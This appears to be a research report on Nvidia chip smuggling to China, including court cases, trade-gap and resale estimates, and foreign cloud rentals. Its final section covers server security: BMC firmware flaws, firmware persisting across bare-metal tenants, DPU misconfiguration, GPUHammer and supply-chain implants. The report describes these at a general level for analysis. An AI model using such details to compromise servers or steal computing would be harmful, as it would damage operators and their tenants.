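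In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the company had little control over diversion because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). According to a Fortune headline about the same hearing, his reason for the sales ban was that Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

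Nvidia sells mostly through server makers and distributors and cannot see everything that happens further down the supply chain. But it knew Megaspeed by name, and Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's Alice Huang attended a party with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang (no relation) in 2024 after committing to buy $2 billion worth of GPUs. What Nvidia knew, and when, is still in dispute. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

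### From blacklist to indictment

The joint statement of 16 November 2026 confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that diversion had occurred. A committee of government departments decides on these listings and needs much less evidence than a criminal court does.

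The first criminal charges to mention Megaspeed came on 8 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that prosecutors had added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to an existing case about Supermicro servers. They allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged for the servers to be shipped to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military.

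In 2025, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). Checking Nvidia's "no sell" list would not catch an order from an unknown company in Japan unless the seller also investigated that company.

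Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

The case that Shao joined began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Liaw along with Supermicro employee Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and outside broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege a scheme worth about $2.5 billion, in which a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers on paper and passed them on to China.

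The FBI says the defendants in the alleged smuggling scheme fabricated documents and set out bogus equipment for auditors to count, according to Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes the equipment as replicas that stood in for servers already shipped to China, and says they were also meant to satisfy US inspectors. If this is right, officials visited the declared site, saw the expected number of machines and left reassured. A check that made each machine start up and identify its chips electronically would have been much harder to pass, though it takes longer and needs the owner's cooperation.

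Sun signed a plea agreement in September 2026, the only known court outcome so far. The agreement is good evidence that a crime occurred, but it does not prove the allegations against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

### Smaller American cases

The evidence is firmer in a smaller Texas case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods. The export declaration failed as a check. Exporters fill it in themselves, and officials cannot compare it with the contents of every box.

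Some of the other schemes involved little computing power. In a case against a defendant named Ho, prosecutors told the court that 400 Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100, had reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the 400 chips total about 2 million TPP, a sixth of the amount at which renting to a Chinese company now requires a licence. A developer could therefore lawfully rent several times as much computing power as this operation smuggled.

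The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* that a third group of defendants tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have relied on the law against fraud. Between February 2025 and July 2026 they charged four people and four companies with offences including making false representations to buy servers. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The first three men appeared in court in February 2025, over servers from Dell and Supermicro that the home affairs minister valued at about $390 million. The minister said the investigation had started with an anonymous tip and no foreign government had asked for it.

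The defendants are accused of defrauding the server suppliers by misleading them about who would use the machines. A conviction would therefore prove that someone lied to a supplier, but it would not by itself prove that the servers reached China, and the police might never need to establish where they ended up. The same approach could work in any country with an ordinary fraud law, which makes it useful where the government doesn't want to be seen enforcing American policy.

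### Large rentals that broke no known rule

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) repeats the report, but its headline implies that the chips were already installed. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, 4 percent of the planned $2.5 billion. Aivres, which also sold to Megaspeed, was to be the supplier.

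Aivres also supplied Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI developer. Each company in the chain could truthfully say it had followed the rules. Both arrangements far exceed the licence threshold that took effect in November 2026, so the parties would now need a licence.

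In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on rented Nvidia chips. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). Carrying data by hand leaves less network traffic between the data centre and China, so a provider that watches only for large transfers may not detect who its customer is working for.

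| Case | Route | Check that failed | How it came to light | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Resale by an American company; later, allegedly, orders through fronts | Sellers' checks on ownership and destination | Commerce Department monitoring | Criminal investigation; company not charged |
| Supermicro servers | Allegedly, resale through a company in Southeast Asia | Audits and inspections | Joint investigation by the FBI, Justice and Commerce | One plea agreement; one man awaiting trial; two fugitives |
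| Hao Global | Shipments under false descriptions | Export declarations | Federal investigation | Guilty pleas |
| Singapore fraud case | Allegedly, false statements to suppliers | Suppliers' questions about the end user | Anonymous tip | Charges against four people and four companies |
| ByteDance and INF Tech | Rental from a local company | None required | Newspaper reports | No known violation |

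Most of the failed checks relied on what the buyer said about itself. The exception is the alleged use of dummy servers, where officials looked at the equipment but apparently could not tell it was fake.

### No known case of a backdoor

No public case involves a hardware backdoor that gave an unauthorised user computing power. In all the cases above, the end users got chips or machine time because somebody paid for them, and none involved a technician secretly setting up a connection for an outsider. Criminals steal computing power from cloud customers, often to mine cryptocurrency, but typically by using stolen passwords or software flaws. US agents have reportedly hidden location trackers in some chip shipments, but these trackers report the shipment's location and do not let anyone use the chips.

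This absence is only moderate evidence that such backdoors are rare. The agents in these cases were tracing invoices, bank transfers and crates, and had little reason to examine firmware. An intelligence service that discovered a backdoor might also keep it secret. A better reason to think they are rare is that a Chinese developer that could rent thousands of chips lawfully, or buy them through a front company, had little reason to attempt something so much harder. That argument weakens as the easier routes close, so the record up to 2026 may be a poor guide to what happens under the new rental rule.

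### What the court records leave out

Court records miss undetected schemes and reflect where investigators chose to look. A physical shipment leaves customs entries and freight bills in several countries, while a rental leaves a contract and some payment records, usually held privately. Until November 2026, BIS had little reason to ask for those records. The lack of prosecutions over rental therefore reflects what the law allowed and provides almost no evidence of how common rental was.

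The count of seventeen defendants is a similarly weak measure of smuggling, because it would rise if the government assigned more agents, even if the number of smuggled chips stayed the same. The joint statement presents the count as proof of a strong record. C4ADS searched six months of government records for diversion and counted only chips named explicitly in the documents. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

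Publicity affects which investigations authorities disclose. The two departments said they do not usually comment on continuing investigations but were doing so because of the attention on Megaspeed. A company that bought as many chips through a country under less scrutiny, without attracting such attention, might still be unknown.

Prosecutions are also slow. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, and the first charges that mention the company came about two years later, so schemes that began in 2026 may not reach court until 2028. Some of the evidence may never be tested in court, because Shao and Chang are out of reach of the American courts for now, and none of the six other people under investigation in Singapore has been in the country since February 2025.

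## Estimates of scale from trade and rental records

There are no public totals for chips smuggled into China, and cloud providers rarely disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies. Researchers estimate both amounts from customs records, court files, resale adverts and Nvidia's accounts. Their results suggest that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of several hundred thousand H100s, and that Chinese companies were renting at least as much outside China. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

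Most of the estimates use H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a number of H100s based on how many 8-bit operations it performs per second. A B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.3.

### Two records of the same trade

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in official statistics both as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Economists call these paired records mirror trade statistics. The Council on Foreign Relations explains in an article on China's trade data that a persistent gap between the two figures is direct evidence that one side is misreporting.

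*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, applies this method to servers. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is the basis for the estimate that smugglers moved more than $3 billion of chips by this route.

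The inference depends on who has a reason to lie. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a Chinese importer can declare the servers truthfully, while the exporter in Malaysia has more to hide. Malaysia has since intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers falsely declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). However, Malaysia began to require permits for such exports only on 14 July 2025, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). For the first eighteen months of the period, exporters faced possible American investigation but no Malaysian permit requirement.

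The estimate also assumes that the missing servers contained restricted chips, but customs codes alone do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware points out. Some AI servers could also be sold to China legally. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the US restricted it in April 2025. Any H20s that arrived in servers assembled in Malaysia would be in China's figure too.

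### Innocent explanations for the gap

Re-export is probably the most serious alternative explanation. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they are going. If a factory in Penang sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them to a company in Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The figures then differ even though both countries reported accurately. CFR describes a similar effect in trade between China and the United States, where goods passing through Hong Kong pushed American import figures above China's export figures.

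The same convention can hide smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia might enter China's statistics as Taiwanese, in which case the $3.2 billion would not include it. Comparing the servers Malaysia exported to Singapore and Hong Kong with what those two places sent on to China would help show which effect is larger.

Differences in classification could also produce a gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that countries may classify the same product differently, and that GPUs are mostly not recorded under their own customs code, probably because they are shipped inside graphics cards and servers. If Malaysian exporters declared servers as computer parts and Chinese importers declared them as complete machines, Malaysia's parts exports would look too high and its server exports too low by about the same amount. Adding the related codes together would reveal this. But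 a smuggler who declared servers as components would leave the same pattern, so the totals could not distinguish an honest difference in classification from a false declaration.

Timing explains very little of the gap between the two countries' figures. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 appears only in China's figures for 2024 and 2025. If shipping took two weeks and trade was steady, such servers would account for about 2 percent of China's total, or less than $80 million. Servers still in transit at the end of 2025 have the opposite effect, because they appear only in Malaysia's figures. Freight and insurance, which import values normally include and export values do not, would have to multiply the price of a server by six to explain the gap.

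For comparison, CFR finds a cumulative gap of only 1.3 percent in all trade between the US and China from 2018 to 2024. Data for a single product category should be less reliable than data for total trade, because misclassifying an item changes the category but not the total. But a sixfold difference is hard to explain without either extensive re-export or false declarations. The customs data alone can hardly support a stronger claim than "consistent with" smuggling, the wording of Juniewicz's title.

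The gap is also small compared with Malaysia's legitimate trade. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs in April 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap came from smuggling, most of the chips that entered the country could have stayed there.

### Estimates from smuggling cases

Epoch AI has also estimated smuggling from all countries, using reported cases and the resale market in China. The cases it lists from 2024 and 2025 involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or went to China. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power.

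Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, although prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth in the indictment. For Megaspeed, it starts from 50,000 missing chips, the difference between the 136,000 the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia counted at its sites, and allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. It treats the two cases as separate. Prosecutors have since alleged that more than 1,000 Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed, but each server has eight chips, so any double counting would not change the total much.

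The final step is to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This assumption affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The true total would be only a quarter higher than the known amount if they have found 80 percent, but ten times the known amount if they have found 10 percent. The assumption draws on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Like these crimes, chip smuggling leaves financial records, and catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments, but there is no direct evidence that the detection rates are similar.

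This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Estimates from the resale market

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors but spoke to only 25, and the New York Times reported nearly 100 shops but spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

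Epoch AI combines both methods to estimate 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total AI computing power, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined interval is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. The errors may not be fully independent, since reporters repeatedly found Supermicro products on the Chinese black market, and some of those servers may be the ones in the indictment.

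The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 resale listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers may advertise chips they do not yet have, and several may advertise the same ones. CNAS's overall estimate for 2024, which also used news reports, was 140,000 chips, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

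### Why the smuggling estimates differ

The $3.2 billion customs estimate covers one route, while Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents covers all routes. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. That is a plausible share of 660,000, so the two estimates do not conflict, but the customs estimate would also fit a much larger or somewhat smaller total.

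Dollar figures are also hard to compare because resale prices differ from original prices. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI treats this as a resale value, and says that resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged. It converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records might have shown a much lower value for the same servers.

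Estimates also depend on assumptions about the type of chip. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers had brought in 378,000 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 is 23 percent higher. The gap widens to 47 percent in H100-equivalents, at 452,000 against 663,000, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS was badly wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

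### Computing rented to Chinese customers

There is no official count of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. The enforcement arm of BIS did not start listing the countries where they rent it until August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The available information is mostly about individual deals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes a $1.2 billion agreement in December 2025 that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 45 times the amount that now requires a licence. With ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, the total is about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

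American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan expects much of the region's new computing capacity to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it under contracts of five to seven years. Tan does not quantify this share, and reserved capacity may not be running yet. Still, the length of the contracts suggests that these customers planned to depend on rented chips well into the 2030s.

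At least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, according to Tan. This shows interest from the state as well as private companies, but not how many of the eleven succeeded or how much computing they wanted.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is based on chip sales, which Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia by dividing its revenue among its types of chip and using their prices to work out how many of each it sold. King starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 by Nvidia and three other suppliers. He subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million, and then what the leading American AI developers use, which leaves 11 million. A further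 adjustment for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies can't be using all of these, since they include everything that banks, universities and other businesses rent.

King estimates from press reports that Chinese rentals total at least 670,000 H100-equivalents, and thinks the true figure is probably close to that. A ChinaTalk simulation gave about 1 million. Both totals are several times the size of the three deals above, so they depend heavily on other reports and on assumptions about them.

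Another way to estimate how much computing Chinese companies rent would be to subtract what they own from what they use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from the demand side that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the newsletter's supply-side figure, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork and says that both figures could be wrong. Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of about 2 million. These totals differ by more than King's lower estimate of rental, so this method cannot yet show how much China rents.

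### Smuggling and rental compared

| What the figure covers | Method | H100-equivalents | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling through Malaysia | Customs records | About 130,000–210,000, converted from $3.2 billion | 2024–25 |
| Alleged smuggling | Court files and news reports | 282,000 | 2024–25 |
| All smuggling | Cases and resale market | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | To end of 2025 |
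| Reported rental | News reports | 670,000 | May 2026 |
| All rental | Simulation | About 1 million | By May 2026 |
| Upper limit on rental | Chip sales minus other uses | 9 million | Chips sold by end of 2025 |

The central estimate for smuggling and the lower estimate for rental are almost equal, but only the smuggling figure includes a large allowance for undetected cases. Publicly reported rental is more than twice as large as publicly alleged smuggling. Part of that difference may arise because companies had less reason to hide a lawful lease than a crime. Even so, rental was probably a larger source of computing than smuggling for Chinese companies by early 2026.

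Comparing Tencent's deal with Megaspeed's missing chips in dollars would be misleading. The deal works out at $80,000 per chip, more than twice the average cost of the missing chips, but that price covers use of the chips, electricity and maintenance, and Tencent will not own the chips when the contract ends. Smuggled chips, by contrast, remain in China for as long as they work.

All the estimates in the table, and Tan's figures on contracts and state-linked bodies, predate the November 2026 rule on remote access. Stalled financing may also have made forecasts of capacity in Southeast Asia out of date. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, days before the rule appeared, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped.

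Licence applications under the rule could produce the first official figures on rental, but they would leave out customers below the threshold and those who conceal their ownership. Chinese companies that rented openly until November have a new reason to hide their rentals, so future press reports may cover a smaller share of rental than King's did.

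## Flaws and suspected tampering in deployed servers

Evidence that someone secretly took control of another company's servers has to come from examining the machines, because the intruder would not appear in customs records or rental contracts. Researchers who examine servers keep finding serious flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the small computers that administrators use to control servers remotely, and attackers have exploited some of these flaws. But nobody has publicly identified a server that an outsider altered so they could run AI jobs on it.

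### What control of a BMC allows

An attacker who takes over a BMC can do whatever an administrator can do through it, including changing firmware and boot settings, below the level where antivirus software works. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not end that control. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) points out that on some models the BMC can also read the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it.

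Many servers can also control their own BMCs, which accept commands from the server over an internal channel that requires no password. A bare-metal tenant usually has administrator access to the server's operating system, so it may be able to reach the BMC and, through it, a management network shared with many other machines. Careful providers disable this channel while the server is rented.

Mistakes in the provider's software can reopen this path. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) is a security advisory for Ironic, an open-source program that sets up bare-metal servers. In the affected versions, a user with permission to set up a server could also send raw commands to its BMC.

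### Flaws that researchers have found

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a study that two of the company's researchers presented in 2023. They analyzed a copy of a common BMC firmware without its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let them run their own code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords alongside the keys to decrypt them.

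The researchers then used the BMC to take over the server. They gained a command prompt on its operating system without a password, and showed that they could turn off Secure Boot, which stops a server from starting unapproved software. The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers, so the flaws affected several brands. AMI has since issued patches, but each operator has to install them.

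Three years later, Moore reported 123 confirmed flaws in remote-management equipment from 31 makers, 23 of them critical or high-risk. The affected products include OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, and, according to TechSpot, Nvidia's version of it. Moore relied heavily on language models, which processed 38 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in one month of the project, so finding such flaws may no longer require a large team. *Lights Out BMC Research*, published by runZero, the security company Moore runs, says technical details will follow as the makers' disclosure periods end.

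Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login. Moore also found that gaining full control of a BMC was easier than permanently changing its firmware, and that getting from the BMC into the server was harder still. Nvidia's researchers got from the BMC into the server on one system, but their result does not show that every BMC flaw exposes the server.

Scans suggest that vulnerable BMCs are common. Moore counted about 82,000 BMCs on the public internet and examined another 130,000 on corporate networks. Including the newly found flaws, an attacker could take over 23 percent of the remote-management devices on the internet and 29 percent of those on corporate networks without a password. More than a fifth of the internet devices were decoys, which lowers the 23 percent figure. The corporate figure is probably the better guide for data centres, since operators normally keep BMCs off the internet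 and rely on network barriers to protect them.

Two separate scans found similar numbers of BMCs with an old weakness that reveals data an attacker can use to guess the BMC's password offline. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found nearly 25,000, and Moore's slides give about 24,000. TechSpot's figure for Moore's research, as many as 75,000, looks too high. Lava could work out the factory passwords of some HPE servers in under a minute and those of some Supermicro servers in about an hour. Neither scan counted AI servers separately.

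### Flaws that attackers have exploited

In June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. The flaw lets an attacker skip the login by making a request appear to come from the server itself. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells firmware security, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but CISA's listing independently confirms that someone exploited it. Neither organisation identifies the attackers, their victims or their purpose.

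Attacks on BMCs had begun years earlier. Moore dates the use of an HPE flaw to 2017 and 2018. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware in the BMC firmware of HPE servers. When administrators tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command.

iLOBleed is probably the clearest public example of an implant in working servers, because researchers recovered the malicious code and could study it. Its known function was destruction. Lava also found ransom notes on some exposed BMCs. Both kinds of attacker had enough control to try running their own software on the servers, but neither case involved stolen AI computing.

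### Firmware changes that outlast a rental

A bare-metal server may pass through dozens of customers. In 2018 Eclypsium tested whether one customer's firmware changes would persist for the next. Its researchers rented a server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud service, at a data centre with few machines of that type, which improved their chances of getting the same one again. They recorded its serial number, changed a single bit in a comment in the BMC firmware, and added an extra BMC user account. Then they returned the server and rented machines from another account until they got it again.

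IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra user but not the altered firmware. The BMC's logs and main password were also unchanged, so a new customer could learn about the previous one, and a previous customer could still know the password.

The experiment showed that IBM was not replacing the firmware between customers, on hardware that Eclypsium already knew to be vulnerable. Because the altered bit was harmless, the experiment did not show that a working implant could pass from one customer to another. IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10. IBM then began to reinstall the factory firmware on every BMC between customers, erase its logs and change its passwords, according to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019). IBM said it had found no sign of malicious use.

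IBM's new process covered even BMCs that reported up-to-date firmware. This matters because the BMC itself supplies the version number, and iLOBleed showed that malicious firmware can report a false one.

Nvidia's NICo software now automates much of this cleaning for bare-metal providers. Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* says NICo blocks communication between the server and its BMC while a tenant has the machine. Afterwards, it erases the drives, resets some of the network hardware and checks the firmware again. Attestation is off by default. Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* lists reinstalling the firmware as an extra manual step, done only if the site's policy requires it. A provider that uses the default settings therefore does less than IBM promised in 2019, and would depend more on what the firmware reports about itself.

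Like BMCs, the data processing units (DPUs) in many AI servers need cleaning. DPUs are network cards with their own processors and operating systems, and providers use them to keep tenants apart. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) explain that reinstalling the server's operating system does not reinstall the DPU's. In Nvidia's default mode, the server's administrator can also install new software on the DPU. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but in a bare-metal cloud the administrator is often the tenant that the DPU is supposed to isolate. After checking only a handful of providers, the researchers found at least one server that left the DPU open to tenants in this way.

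### Leaks between tenants

Nanos and colleagues, who rate GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Most of the providers were "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The researchers looked only for weaknesses that were already public. Some providers had left BMC networks open to tenants. On one cluster, the researchers could see 532 names and addresses on the internal network, some belonging to other customers.

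At another provider, a misconfigured key gave access to the monitoring records of every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The records included live GPU use, project names and the customers of companies reselling the computing capacity.

The most serious case involved outdated and badly configured software at a provider whose tenants shared machines. The researchers ran code in another tenant's account, which they also controlled for the test. This is closer to stealing computing power than anything in the BMC research, because someone who can run code as another tenant may be able to use that tenant's GPUs. The attack required no altered hardware. The researchers say the providers have fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they had. The article does not report how many of the 25 had each flaw, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the flaws are.

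Data can also leak through a GPU's memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a provider does not clear this memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what remains. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a related leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, in which one program could recover parts of a user's conversation with a language model running in another program. Nvidia's GPUs were not affected. Nvidia's *Key Capabilities* lists GPU memory among the things NICo erases between tenants, but the company's detailed cleaning checklist does not mention it.

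GPUHammer, an attack that University of Toronto researchers published in 2025, corrupts data rather than reading it. The attack repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip, which can flip bits in neighbouring parts. On an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to almost zero. Error-correcting memory stops the flips the researchers produced, and they produced none on an A100, a data centre chip. A tenant can use GPUHammer to harm others sharing the same GPU, but not to gain extra computing power.

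### Tampering before delivery

The best-documented tampering with equipment in transit was by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Documents that Edward Snowden took from the agency, published in 2014, describe how its staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed implants and sent it on. They include photographs of staff opening a Cisco box. A separate NSA catalogue, which Der Spiegel published in 2013, listed implants for Dell and HP servers. These documents are strong evidence because they are the agency's own records, but they concern spying on selected targets.

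In the most disputed case, Bloomberg reported in October 2018 that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied this in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test samples of its motherboards, and the firm found no malicious hardware.

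In February 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account, based on interviews with more than 50 people. It reported that American officials had been investigating tampering with Supermicro products for about a decade, and described malicious firmware as well as added chips. Supermicro again rejected the claims, and Bloomberg stands by both reports.

Nobody has publicly shown an altered board in the eight years since the 2018 report claimed widespread tampering. This is substantial evidence against the claim, because a laboratory could photograph and X-ray an added chip, and boards spread across almost 30 companies would have given many engineers a chance to find one. It is weaker evidence against tampering with a few boards aimed at particular targets, since an intelligence agency might have seized those and kept them secret. Altered firmware would be harder to find than an extra chip, and altered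 circuitry inside a chip would be harder still.

In the most recent case, Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had placed location trackers in shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) summarises the report. Most trackers were in the packaging, but in at least one case they were inside the servers. The largest were about the size of a smartphone. Dell said it knew of no such programme, and Supermicro declined to discuss its security practices. Nvidia, which has also denied Chinese suggestions of a backdoor in its H20 chip, said, "we don't install secret tracking devices in our products".

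The report relies on anonymous sources, though they describe particular shipments. If it is right, government agents opened crates of AI servers on their way from the factory to the buyer, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Someone at a reseller or freight company would have a similar opportunity. Smugglers responded to the trackers by searching shipments and removing those they found. A buyer can find a phone-sized device by searching a shipment, but would have to check the firmware itself to find out whether it had been altered.

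### Would stolen computing power leave traces?

Server owners should notice if someone else is secretly running large AI jobs on their machines, which is one reason to doubt that this is happening. Unlike a quick copy of model weights from one machine, a large job would keep many chips drawing power, showing up as busy and exchanging data for weeks or months.

A rough example shows how visible such a job could be. Suppose a thief secretly used 500 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The job would take almost eight months and occupy 63 servers, drawing up to about 640 kilowatts. At $2 per chip-hour, the owner would lose about $5.6 million in rent. An owner who compared the number of chips in use with the number rented out would find a difference of 500.

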